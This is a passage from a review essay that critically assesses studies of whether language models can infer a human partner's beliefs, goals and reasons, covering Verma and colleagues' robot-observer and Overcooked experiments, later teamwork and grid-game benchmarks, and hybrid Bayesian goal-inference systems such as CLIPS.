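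In a shared kitchen, a player describing their reasoning aloud would have to be out of their partner's earshot, or the commentary would change the game. Chen and colleagues' Map Task study used occasional recordings instead of a continuous commentary.

### Five kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is the answer against which a model's answer is scored. For a person's reasons, researchers use at least five kinds:

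| Ground truth | What a match shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An answer written by an expert | The model agrees with a specialist about what someone in that situation would think | The specialist may be wrong about this person |
| A report at the moment of action | The model named something the person was attending to | Habits and unnoticed influences are missing |
| An explanation given afterwards | The model agrees with the person's own account | The person may be guessing, or going along with the question |
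| Annotation by observers who see more than the model | The model reached the observers' conclusion from less evidence | The observers and the model may share a mistaken assumption |
| A model fitted to the person's choices | The account agrees with a pattern in what the person did | Other patterns may fit equally well |

Expert answers are most reliable when the person is fictional. In the story of the pearl diver, Mei believes there is a pearl in the oyster because the writer gave her that belief. An expert can only infer what a real cook was thinking, so a match between the model's answer and the expert's shows that they agree, but not that they are right.

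Observers can improve on this if the missing information is visible. Annotators who watch a video of a team can see where people were looking, information that a model given only the transcript lacks. But video doesn't show whether a cook put the onion down out of habit. Agreement among annotators doesn't establish the reason either, since the people who judged the job applicant and the observers agreed closely on ratings that were wrong.

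Researchers can estimate a person's reasons without asking for them by fitting a model to the person's choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave people 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. From these choices, they estimated how much weight each person gave each attribute and whether the person used any of three shortcuts, such as choosing by a single attribute. After choosing, the participants reported how they thought they had decided.

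The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.80 on average, and at 0.86 in a repeat of the study. The correlation was 0.57 for choices between films. People were less accurate about their method. Only 35% to 47% correctly identified the whole combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also paid observers to work out the weights and shortcuts after seeing all of another person's choices. The observers did worse than the people who made the choices. Their average correlation with the estimated weights was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This result is hard to reconcile with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people know no more about their own reasons than a well-informed stranger does.

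However, Ericsson and Simon would expect good reports here, because the attributes appeared in a table and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. In the stocking study, nobody had listed position as an attribute.

The fitted weights are also estimates. The method assumes that people keep the same weights throughout and that attributes don't interact, so it would misdescribe someone who cares about traffic only when the home is small. Like the calculation about the onion, the method can choose only among the explanations on its list. The study's strongest evidence is the close agreement between people's reports and the fitted weights. Errors in the reports and errors in the model have different causes, so the two are unlikely to agree this closely by accident. A study of cooks could likewise fit a model to their moves and compare it with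 what they say as they play.

### Why a plausible rationale may be false

Asking people to rate how human or convincing a rationale sounds is easier than these checks, but it doesn't test whether the rationale is accurate. Johansson and colleagues had three raters score participants' explanations for detail, confidence and emotion, without knowing which ones followed a swap. Explanations of choices that people had never made scored the same as explanations of their actual choices. Raters would probably rely on detail, confidence and emotion to decide whether a rationale sounded genuine.

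If Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, raters are also likely to favour the wrong answer in some cases. Raters judge a reason by common ideas about why people do things. "The knit was finer" fits those ideas better than "it was on the right", although position influenced the shoppers. Language models should be good at producing reasons that fit common ideas, since people often give such reasons in writing.

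*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about actions. Earlier studies had found simulated behaviour "believable", mostly by asking people for their impressions. Lu and colleagues instead compared models' predictions with what online shoppers actually did next, and the best model working from a prompt alone was right 11.86% of the time. They also had a language model write a reason for each recorded action, to help other models predict the shoppers' behaviour, but they say these reasons are not meant to reproduce what the shoppers thought. Reasons from people are much scarcer. Another shopping dataset they used has only 604 human-annotated rationales for 28,904 actions.

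Comparing a model's rationale with the person's own is better than asking for impressions, but a model can still score well by relying on common knowledge. In the job-application study, observers who had seen only short descriptions of the details closely matched participants' average reports. A useful check would be to compare the model's account of one cook's move with several cooks' explanations of the same move. If it matches the other cooks' explanations as well as it matches this cook's, the model has probably described what cooks usually say.

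### Predicting a case where the reasons diverge

Researchers can also test an account of someone's reasons by checking whether it predicts what the person does in a new situation, which doesn't require deciding whose explanation to trust. As with the onion, rival accounts have to predict different actions in that situation. Otherwise, a wrong account can predict almost as well as the right one.

Suppose a cook uses the counter because the corridor seems blocked. With the earlier numbers, the cook puts the onion on the counter with probability 0.8 when the partner is in the way and 0.1 when the path is clear. A model built on the wrong account, that the cook likes passing onions, will predict the counter every time. If the path is blocked in 95 of 100 test scenes, the right account will predict 80.5% of the moves on average and the wrong one 76.5%. In the five scenes with a clear path, the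 right account will be correct 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%, but an overall score would hide nearly all of this difference.

A model might predict a person's next move correctly without using its account of their reasons. It may have written that the cook was worried about collisions, then predicted the move from what cooks usually do. One way around this is to give the written account to somebody else and have them make the prediction.

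Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment from the 1970s in which people learned to sort items into a category and wrote down the rule they were using. A week later, they and a group of strangers sorted the test items using the written rules. The people's second sorts matched the strangers' sorts more closely than they matched their own first sorts, so they had evidently used some knowledge the first time that they didn't write down. Still, all the sorts agreed fairly well, so the rules captured most of what people were doing.

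Researchers could give the model's account of the cook to people who have never watched this cook play, and ask them to predict what the cook will do when the corridor is clear. A second group would make the same predictions from an account of a different cook. If the first group predicts no better than the second, the account contains nothing useful about this cook in particular, however convincing it sounds.

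### Changing what the reason names

The other strong test is to change what the reason refers to and see whether the behaviour changes. Nisbett and Wilson did this by removing the description of the crib from a story. Readers said that the description had moved them, but the story moved people just as much without it. If a model's explanation is that a cook used the counter because the partner was coming, an experimenter can keep the partner away and leave everything else the same.

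The experimenters who used the story had to compare different groups, because someone who has read a passage can't then be tested as if they hadn't. Their result shows that readers were wrong on average, but not that any particular reader was. A cook can play the same scene several times with the partner in different places, so experimenters can test an account of one person's reasons. They need several repetitions because people are inconsistent, but the cook may start to play differently after noticing what is going on.

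A real reason can fail this test if the person had a second reason that was enough on its own. Suppose the corridor was blocked and a soup was ready, and either would have made the cook put the onion on the counter. Clearing the corridor wouldn't change what the cook does, because the cook still needs a free hand for the soup. The experimenter has to try all four combinations: both conditions, each one alone, and neither. If the cook puts the onion on the counter whenever at least one condition holds, and carries it round when neither does, both reasons were real.

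The opposite mistake is to dismiss a stated reason because something else also had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their participants may often have been right to say that another factor influenced them more than the one the experimenters changed.

Another useful test is to change an influence that nobody would think to name. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues, which can alter how people choose, and then testing whether people can report the change. The same idea would work for a language model. Suppose a cook habitually uses the right-hand pot when two pots are equally close, and an experimenter confirms this by moving the partner around without affecting the choice. If a model is given those games and its explanation is still that the cook was making room for the partner, that explanation is a common one that doesn't fit this cook.

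## What did the first tests of models as human proxies find?

In 2023 and 2024, Verma and colleagues published two early studies of whether a language model could answer in place of a person who watches or works with a robot. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. But the studies covered reasons as well as answers, and they include a clear case of a model answering from knowledge the person didn't have.

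### Three scenarios with an observer

The 2023 study, a workshop paper, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six older OpenAI models. Each model read three descriptions of a robot at work, in which the human observer lacked some information. The prompt described what the robot knew and what the observer could see, and the model had to work out what difference the missing information would make.

In one scenario, a rover collects resources and makes observations on a grid of nine cells. An observer can see the whole grid but doesn't know how the rover plans its route. At one point the rover moves from cell 4 to cell 1 and straight back. Verma and colleagues told the model to imagine being the observer and asked whether this detour was explicable, and why. The expected answer was no, because the observer wouldn't realise that the rover had gone to look at the neighbouring cell.

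Another scenario was about Fetch tucking in its arms before it moves, and the expected answer was again no. In the last scenario, a commander in a search-and-rescue mission looks at a building from above and has to choose between two medical kits.

The expected answers came from earlier robotics research, some of it co-written by Kambhampati. Verma and colleagues judged for themselves whether each model's answer matched, and whether its reason was correct too:

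| Model | Rover | Fetch | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Answer and reason | Answer and reason | Wrong |
| GPT-3.5 | Answer and reason | Answer and reason | Answer only |
| text-davinci-003 | Wrong | Answer and reason | Answer only |
| text-davinci-002 | Answer and reason | Wrong | Answer only |
| text-davinci-001 | Wrong | Answer only | Answer only |
| text-curie-001 | No response | Wrong | Answer and reason |
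| text-babbage-001 | No response | No response | Wrong |
| text-ada-001 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The models gave the expected answer in 12 of the 24 cases, and in seven of those they also gave a correct reason. Four of the other five were in the rescue scenario.

The rover and Fetch questions were easier than they look, because the expected answer to both was "not explicable" and a model that always gave that answer would have got both right. The Fetch prompt also nearly stated the reason, since it said that the need to tuck "is not obvious" to the human, who might think it unnecessary. In the rover plan given to the model, the rover doesn't observe anything in cell 1. GPT-4 answered that the detour didn't seem to contribute to the task, which is true of that plan, so it could have reached its answer without considering what the observer didn't know.

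### Two medical kits

The rescue scenario is a better test because the model has to set aside information in the prompt. The commander has to take one of two kits to the triage room. One is heavy and nearby, and the other is light and across the hall, close to the triage room. The prompt gives both weights, but the model has to choose which kit it would carry if it saw the building from above and had no other information about the kits.

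Verma and colleagues expected the commander to take the nearer kit, since the view from above doesn't show which is lighter. GPT-4 chose the other one "because it is closer to the triage location and lighter". The commander could see that this kit was closer to the triage room but had no way of knowing that it was lighter. GPT-4 had read the weights in the prompt and used them to explain the commander's choice.

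The other half of GPT-4's reason is more defensible than you would expect from its score. The commander is going to the triage room anyway, and would have to carry the near kit the whole way but the far kit for only a small part of it. Someone who knew nothing about the weights might well prefer the far kit. Verma and colleagues didn't put this question to any people, so the expected answer is an expert's judgement about what a commander would do. GPT-4's answer may have been reasonable, even though only one of its two reasons was good.

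GPT-3.5 did the opposite, picking the near kit without giving a correct reason. A robot that used only the answers would have done better with GPT-3.5 in this building. But an answer that doesn't depend on what the commander can see might easily be wrong in a building where the kits are in different places.

Verma and colleagues report only one version of the scenario. Changing the kits' weights would show which consideration mattered to GPT-4. If it still chose the far kit when that kit was heavier, the distance to the triage room was probably enough to explain its choice. If it switched to the near kit, it was relying on a fact the commander didn't know.

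The only model to get both the answer and the reason right was text-curie-001, a small model that had failed on Fetch and given no response on the rover. There were only two kits to choose from, so one success from a weak model isn't much evidence. Verma and colleagues write that in the rescue task the models could predict the human's answer but needed to reason better. This is true of GPT-3.5 and the davinci models, but GPT-4 did not predict the expected answer.

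### Seven sub-tasks in the kitchen

Verma and colleagues used *Overcooked* to test models in the co-actor's role. They described the rules and told each model to imagine being a human player paired with an AI agent, with no communication between them. The model then had to list seven events, or sub-tasks, that would be reasonable for the team to accomplish. It did this once for the game in general and once for each of three layouts.

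They compared the answers with a list from an earlier study, which had used it to represent human preferences when training AI partners. It contains these seven events:

- putting an onion, dish or soup on the counter;
- picking up an onion, dish or soup from the counter;
- taking an onion from the dispenser;
- taking a dish from the dispenser;
- putting an onion in the pot;
- collecting a finished soup from the pot with a dish;
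- delivering a soup to the serving area.

The table gives the number of matches out of seven for the five larger models. The last column compares each model's list for the general game with lists that people wrote, where an item is a match if at least one person wrote something similar.

| Model | Asymmetric Advantages | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit | General game | Any participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
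| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| text-davinci-001 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

GPT-4 scored best on the general game, but across the three layouts it matched 11 of 21, one fewer than GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-002. Verma and colleagues speculate that it was too poor at planning to understand how each layout changed the task.

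GPT-4's answer for Forced Coordination fits that explanation. The human was on the side of the kitchen with the onions and dishes, so the AI couldn't reach any onions until the human passed them across. But in its list, GPT-4 had the AI fetching onions and putting them on the counter, and the human picking them up and passing them back.

For the general game, GPT-4's list included chopping the onions at a chopping board, although neither chopping nor a board is in the prompt. Players chop ingredients in the commercial game, so the model was probably drawing on training data about that game. It also listed waiting for the soup to cook, which isn't one of the seven expected events.

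GPT-4 missed two expected events, putting things on the counter and picking them up from it, which let one cook pass an onion to the other. Without them, its list contains only steps that one cook could do alone, divided between two cooks. GPT-4 did include passing onions in Counter Circuit, but the prompt for that layout had already explained that players pass onions over the counter.

Even a perfect score would have shown little about how a partner reasons, because the expected list covers nearly every useful action in the game but leaves out who should do each one, when, and why. Verma and colleagues used the same list for every layout, though the layouts call for different strategies. They also judged the matches themselves. For Counter Circuit, for example, they counted five matches for GPT-4, where a more generous reader could count six.

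### What the participants thought

In a user study, seventeen people with varying experience of *Overcooked* read the same description as the models, watched one-minute videos of the game and wrote their own lists. They then saw GPT-4's list, described as coming from an "unknown source", next to their own. On average, they rated how well the two matched at 3.8 out of 5. When asked whether a human had written GPT-4's list, they gave an average of 3.5, but disagreed with each other much more. Verma and colleagues suggest that the list may have been too long, orderly and well written to pass for a person's.

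Participants wrote their own lists first, which kept them from simply copying GPT-4's. But they rated no other list for comparison. They might have given 3.8 to any sensible onion soup recipe, or to another participant's list. Having them rate one of these as a control would have shown whether 3.8 was high.

Giving credit for a match with any one participant is an even weaker measure. Suppose only 15% of people would list a given sub-task. The chance that at least one of 17 people lists it is 1 − 0.85¹⁷, or about 94%. A model could therefore score close to seven out of seven even if its list hardly resembled any single person's.

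A model can also score well on this measure by making the same mistakes as people. Only 53% of the participants wrote lists in which everything was possible in the game. GPT-4 scored seven out of seven against their lists, so someone had apparently written something close enough to chopping onions to count as a match. Repeating a common mistake is a success for a proxy that has to predict what people will say, but not for a robot that has to decide what the team should do next.

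### A proxy but not a substitute

Verma and colleagues conclude that a model can be a reasonable proxy for human preferences, but not a substitute for them. A proxy in their sense reflects only the preferences that people generally share, while a substitute would also have to reflect what a particular person wants. They left out which player should do which job because they found that these preferences usually differ from person to person. A proxy might therefore indicate that the team needs three onions in the pot, but not that a particular cook would rather fetch dishes.

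The distinction is sensible, but there is little evidence that the models were good enough even as proxies. That evidence consists of three questions about observers, four lists per model and the opinions of 17 people. General knowledge of robots or cooking would be enough to answer most of the questions.

The study also did not test whether models can reconstruct a person's reasons, since all its prompts called for forward simulation. In a backward version of the rescue scenario, the model would read that the commander walked past the near kit and took the far one, and would have to explain why. The commander may have wanted a shorter carry, heard that the near kit was heavy, or left it for somebody else. The model would have to weigh these explanations and decide what other information it needed.

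### Twenty situations, each with two questions

The 2024 study was larger, and its conclusions were more sceptical. Verma and colleagues wrote 20 situations, one for each combination of five settings and four types of robot behaviour. The settings were a robot crossing a grid with blocked cells, the design of a grid for a robot to cross, a rescue mission, a robot handling cargo at a port, and Fetch. The types of behaviour were explicable, legible, predictable and obfuscatory. Obfuscatory behaviour, the opposite of legible behaviour, keeps the observer unsure which of several goals the robot has.

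For each situation, a model was first asked for a label, such as whether the observer would find the plan explicable. If it answered correctly, it was then asked to pick the reason from three options. For Fetch, the options were that tucking in its arms seemed unnecessary, that picking up the block seemed unnecessary, and that no plan is explicable.

The second question is the closest either study comes to asking why someone made a judgement. But the judgement was the one Verma and colleagues expected, not one a real observer had made. The question is also fairly easy because the third option is usually absurd.

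They gave the same descriptions and questions to 100 people, 20 for each setting. Unlike the models, everyone answered both questions, and the wording of the second revealed the expected answer to the first. Averaged over the five settings, the results were:

| Type of behaviour | Gave the expected label | Picked the expected reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | 44% | 76% |
| Legible | 80% | 72% |
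| Predictable | 83% | 62% |
| Obfuscatory | 75% | 78% |

Verma and colleagues take the overall accuracy, at least 69% in every setting, as evidence that ordinary people can answer the questions, which is fair for three of the four types. For the fourth, explicability, only a minority gave the expected label. Only six of the 20 people who read about Fetch found its plan inexplicable, so a model that gave the "correct" answer would have been wrong about the other 14. A robot that relied on this model would change its plan to satisfy an objection that most observers didn't have.

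The second question has a different problem, because it asked many participants to explain a judgement they hadn't made. In the Fetch situation, 17 of the 20 participants chose the expected reason, that the tuck seemed unnecessary, but at least 11 of those 17 had just said that the plan was explicable. They were much like the people who justified choosing a photograph they had rejected. Their answers show that they could recognise a plausible reason, but not why anyone had judged the plan as they did.

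The rescue situation suggests that people may also make GPT-4's mistake with the medical kits. The commander can handle only light kits, so the robot fetches the light one from across the hall instead of the heavy one nearby. According to Verma and colleagues, the observer, who doesn't know the weights, should find this inexplicable, but 13 of the 20 participants found it explicable. They had read the weights in the description, as GPT-4 had, and may have failed to ignore them. Or they may have assumed that the robot had a good reason for going further.

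### How GPT-4 did before the changes

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on three types of behaviour and equally well on predictability. Verma and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The gap was 0.04 between GPT-4 and the participants, and 0.3 between GPT-4 and the expected answers. With 20 two-choice questions, a gap of 0.3 means at least six answers differed from the expected ones, so GPT-4 probably got no more than 14 right.

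Verma and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's answers were more like ordinary people's than the experts'. The test can't establish that by itself, because it compares overall distributions. GPT-4 and the participants could have answered the same number of questions correctly but got different ones right.

Participants also rated the explanations GPT-4 wrote in its own words. Average ratings ranged from 3.47 out of 5 for explicability to 4.23 for legibility. One of the worst explanations was for Fetch, where GPT-4 said the plan was inexplicable because the block was already where it needed to be. This was false and didn't mention the tuck. GPT-4 had given the right reason for Fetch in 2023, but the prompt largely contained it. The 2024 prompt for this situation no longer explained that the robot had to tuck or that people might not realise this.

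In the rescue situation, by contrast, GPT-4 now gave the expected reason, that the robot had gone for the kit further away. These reversals show that one prompt can establish little about a model's ability to give reasons. It is unclear whether GPT-4 had got better or worse, because the wording of the prompts, and perhaps the version of GPT-4, had changed between the studies.

### Three tests of robustness

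Verma and colleagues then changed the situations to see whether GPT-4's answers depended on the right things.

The uninformative-context test adds a detail that shouldn't matter. In one situation, the robot Fetch picks up a block and steps left, towards one of two possible destinations, so its goal is legible. The changed version adds a label to the robot reading "Not a Legible Agent", but the observer can't read, so the behaviour is still legible. GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four types of behaviour. The label contradicted the expected answer in nearly all the situations, so GPT-4 was apparently influenced by words the observer couldn't read. This is the same kind of error as using the weight of the medical kit.

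The inconsistent-belief test adds that the observer can't see the robot acting, which should change the answer. The model can now also answer "can't say", which is the expected answer every time. GPT-4 got one of the 20 right, so it mostly failed to respond to an important detail, after responding to an irrelevant one in the label test.

The score of one in 20 probably makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. The prompt still described the robot's plan in full and asked the model to imagine being the observer, so GPT-4 may have judged the plan it had just read. In the four situations about designing a grid, the question was about the grid itself, and someone could answer it without seeing the robot move. Even without those four, GPT-4 got at most one of 16 right.

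In the conviction test, Verma and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times. They reasoned that a system that really understood the observer would give the same answer every time, even if that answer was wrong. GPT-4 kept switching between yes and no, and GPT-3.5 often gave irrelevant replies.

However, the main version of this test set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to its maximum of 2. At a temperature of 1, a model that favours "yes" over "no" by nine to one has a 35% chance of saying yes ten times in a row. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of those odds, making them three to one, and the chance of ten yeses drops to about 6%. A model that switches often at this setting may therefore still prefer one answer fairly strongly. At a temperature of 0, almost any model would look consistent. A more informative test would have reported how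 often GPT-4 gave each answer at an ordinary setting and compared that with how people divided on the same question.

### Would people pass the same tests?

To test whether people are more robust, Verma and colleagues showed 20 new participants videos of a real Fetch robot picking up a block and stepping left. With the ordinary video, 90% recognised the plan as legible. When the robot wore a label in print too small to read, 85% did. With a blurred video, 75% answered "can't say" and the rest answered "no".

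These participants did much better than GPT-4, but they had an easier task. They couldn't read the label or see the robot clearly themselves, whereas GPT-4 was given the facts and had to work out from a sentence that the observer didn't know them. Participants in the rescue situation had a task more like GPT-4's, and they often failed to give the expected answer. A fair comparison would give people the changed descriptions in writing, for all 20 situations instead of one.

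Verma and colleagues also showed frames from the videos to a version of GPT-4 that could process images. The unreadable label didn't affect its answers. In three of four trials with the blurred frames, it answered that it couldn't see the robot clearly but still judged the plan legible. So it could report that its view was obscured without taking this into account when judging the plan. A confusing description is a less likely explanation here, though the result comes from only one scene.

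Verma and colleagues conclude that language models have no theory of mind, and that the good results on the original questions were an illusion. They cite earlier work that treats a single failure on the uninformative-context test as enough to rule out the ability. That standard seems too strict, because it would also mean that the participants who gave unexpected labels have no theory of mind. But the failures are good evidence against the narrower claim that GPT-4 reached its correct answers by working out what the observer could see and know. If it had done so consistently, an unreadable label would not have made it fail.

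For a robot's designer, reliability matters more than whether the model has a theory of mind in some deeper sense. A robot might query the model about hundreds of plans, in rooms full of signs and objects that are irrelevant to the task. A proxy that changes its answer because of these irrelevant details is unsafe to rely on, even if it scores as well as people do on descriptions without them.

### Since 2024

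Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either study on models from 2025 or 2026. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, and would probably handle the medical kits correctly if asked directly, but there are no scores to confirm this. The scenarios have also been public long enough that they could be in newer models' training data, so a useful rerun would need new scenarios.

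A review of later evidence, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that language models now match people on static tests of theory of mind, in which a model reads a description and answers a question. Models also represent what someone believes separately from what is true. But the link between these representations and planning is still unreliable, and often works only when something explicitly activates it. A current model might represent the fact that the commander can't tell which kit is lighter, yet fail to use this when planning which kit a robot should fetch.

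*Position*, a 2025 paper on what is wrong with theory-of-mind benchmarks, distinguishes answering questions about another agent from adapting to that agent's behaviour. Many of the open-source models it covers answered questions well but struggled to adapt, even to partners that behaved in very simple ways. Both studies by Verma and colleagues tested only answers to questions. Some later tests use records of people working together. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, for example, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) compare models' accounts of what teammates believe with those of annotators who watched the teams on video.

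## How well do newer models read a partner during a shared task?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give models more to work with than Verma and colleagues did, such as transcripts of real teamwork, a partner's movements together with a request, or a whole game to play. They test whether a model can work out what a partner believes or wants, and sometimes whether it can act on the answer. None tests whether a model can infer why the partner chose one action over another, so they offer only indirect evidence about inferring reasons.

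### Following two people through a building

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used recordings of a search task in which a "searcher" walks round a building while a "director" with a map guides them by voice. The pair must find coloured boxes, mark them on the map and move some blocks. The map is slightly wrong, so the two sometimes believe different things. Six of the 23 recorded dialogues, with 1,142 utterances in all, come with video from a camera on the searcher's head.

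After each utterance, a model filled in a form with nine fields: what each person believed, what each thought the other believed, what each wanted, what each had agreed to do, and any belief they shared. The models were o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma, all since superseded. Two students filled in the same form from the transcript alone. The ground truth came from annotators who also had the video.

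The form had no field for reasons, and its entries could use only a short list of terms such as "at", "holding", "go" and "find". The study therefore tests beliefs, goals and commitments.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz distinguish four types of error. Suppose the video shows the searcher in room 3, looking at a pink box, and the director now wants to send them to corridor 2. A model working from the transcript could make any of these mistakes:

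- Belief contradiction: it puts the pink box in room 2 in the searcher's beliefs, which is incompatible with the ground truth.
- False belief: it has the searcher believe that there is a green box in room 3. The ground truth doesn't explicitly deny this, but the video shows that it's wrong.
- Unsupported belief: it adds that the searcher's goal is to follow the director's directions, which the ground truth neither confirms nor rules out.
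- Omission: it records no change in the director's goal.

They rank contradictions as the most serious and omissions as the least, but gave all four equal weight in the scores. Added up over the six dialogues, the counts were:

| | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma | People without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief contradictions | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
| False beliefs | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Unsupported beliefs | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
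| Omissions | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
| Errors per utterance | 1.08 | 2.97 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| Average score | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The scores are relative, with 0 for the dialogue with the most errors per utterance and 1 for the one with the fewest, so a high score doesn't mean a model was usually right. The best result, o3-mini's on the second dialogue, contained 120 errors in 147 utterances.

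o3-mini and Gemma appeared to do better than people who had the same transcript, but each model judged its own answers, and Claude judged the people's. When Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the first dialogue by hand, they agreed with 88% of the errors o3-mini had found in its own answers, 79% for Gemma and 73% for Claude. They agreed with only 52% of the errors Claude had found in the people's answers.

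This check left 98 errors for the people in the first dialogue, 147 for Gemma, 155 for o3-mini and 383 for Claude. By these counts, the people did clearly better than all three models, whereas the unchecked counts put them level with o3-mini and Gemma. The counts cover only one dialogue, and the check couldn't reveal errors that the judges had missed. For instance, Gemma's single omission may mean that it rarely left anything out, or that it failed to detect its own omissions.

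The judges' instructions may have caused some of the mistakes. One of the examples treats "The searcher is at the cardboard box" and "The searcher is at room 1" as contradictory, although the box could be in room 1.

Unsupported beliefs are the most relevant category here because some of them look like reasons. At one point the director says there is a cubicle on the searcher's right and asks whether there is a door straight ahead. o3-mini added that the director's goal was to confirm features of the environment to navigate accurately. This counted as an error because the ground truth included no such goal. It is still a sensible explanation for the question, and the video can't show whether it is right.

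More than half of o3-mini's errors were of this type, which includes both bad guesses and guesses that nobody could check. Claude made more than twice as many. In a conference poster on the study, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest giving models a map or images and having them express uncertainty instead of speculating.

### Requests that leave something out

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested whether models notice when a person needs more than they ask for, using a grid game called Doors, Keys and Gems. A simulated person, the "principal", wants one of several gems, and doors of various colours block the way. In one scenario, the principal walks up to a red door and asks for the red key. The gem they want is also behind a yellow door, so a helpful partner brings both keys.

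This tests whether a model can infer the principal's goal. The simulation fixes which gem the principal wants, so the ground truth is certain, but the principal has no reason for wanting it for a model to discover.

Saad and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, eight with clear instructions and 12 with incomplete or ambiguous ones. They gave each model a shorter prompt with two explained scenarios and a longer one with seven examples of step-by-step reasoning and extra rules, including an instruction to apply theory of mind. Fifty-two students with backgrounds in science and technology each did ten scenarios, working from much the same information as in the shorter prompt. The table shows how often the models and students inferred the right goal and produced a plan with the right actions in the right order.

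| | Goal, shorter prompt | Goal, longer prompt | Plan, shorter prompt | Plan, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | – | 71% | – |

The shorter prompt gives the fairer comparison with people. With that prompt, GPT-4o was significantly worse than people at inferring the goal (p = 0.003), while the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and people fell just short of significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.053). Gemma was significantly worse than people with either prompt.

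With the longer prompt, neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek-R1 differed significantly from people, and Saad and colleagues call their performance comparable. But 20 scenarios are too few to establish that the models match people. GPT-4o got 17 right, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 64% and 95%. The models also had help that the people didn't get.

The longer prompt improved every model's score, but only GPT-4o's improvement was significant (p = 0.039 for goals and 0.002 for plans). The test counts only the scenarios where the two prompts gave different results. The reported figures imply that, with the longer prompt, GPT-4o gained eight correct goals and lost one. DeepSeek-R1 gained four and Gemma five, and neither lost any, but a model with no losses needs at least six gains to reach significance. So the longer prompt may well have helped all three models.

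People did worst on a scenario with two red keys, one behind a blue door. The principal moves towards a blue key and asks for "the red key". Only 56% of participants identified the goal, and some chose the red key behind the blue door when the principal needed the other one. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both answered correctly with the longer prompt.

The models made a different kind of mistake when judging whether an instruction was clear. With the shorter prompt, GPT-4o classed all 20 instructions as unclear, including the eight clear ones. With the longer prompt, it still misjudged five of those eight. A model that treats every request as incomplete will do well on incomplete requests, but it will misread a partner who asks for the red key and wants only that.

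### Combining a language model with Bayes' rule

Hybrid systems divide up the work. They keep a list of hypotheses about the partner and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each, as in inverse planning, while a language model supplies some of the numbers. An early example is CLIPS, which Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, tested on the same doors-and-keys game. It works as follows:

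1. It lists the possible goals, in this case four gems, and gives them equal probability.
2. For each goal, a conventional planning program works out how the person and the assistant would pursue it together. This gives the probability of each move the person might make.
3. If the person speaks, a language model estimates how likely they would be to say those words if they had that plan in mind.
4. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each goal, using both the move and the words.
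5. The assistant chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, taking into account every goal that is still possible.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat as the person acts. To see why both kinds of evidence matter, imagine three gems: a yellow one on the left behind a red door, a blue one on the right behind a red door, and a green one on the left behind a blue door. The person walks left and asks for a red key. With made-up probabilities, the calculation is:

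| Gem | Chance of walking left | Chance of asking for a red key | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Green | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The walk alone would leave the yellow and green gems tied at 0.44, and the request alone would leave yellow and blue tied at 0.45, so only the two together favour yellow.

Across 30 problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the person's words and 0.31 when it used only their movements. People averaged 0.67, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could process images, averaged 0.29, hardly better than guessing among four gems. GPT-4V is now very old, and it saw a single picture while people saw an animation, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. It still shows how much a good structure could add at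 the time, because the language models inside CLIPS were older and weaker than GPT-4V.

An assistant can infer the wrong goal for a person if it counts its own actions as evidence. If it has been standing still and treats this as part of a joint plan, it may conclude that the person has chosen a goal they don't need help with. CLIPS avoids this by using only the person's actions and words as evidence.

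CLIPS can also help without identifying the person's goal. In one problem, the person asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it means a helpful action isn't evidence that the assistant has identified the goal, let alone the reason behind it.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, August 2026) used a language model for the prediction step as well. A person and a robot arm sit on opposite sides of a small grid and build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither can see the other's picture. The robot considers four pictures the person might have, each with an initial probability of 0.25.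 For each picture, GPT-5.4 nano predicts what the person would do, then compares the prediction with what they did. The better the match, the more probable that picture becomes. A separate program checks that the robot's next move is physically possible.

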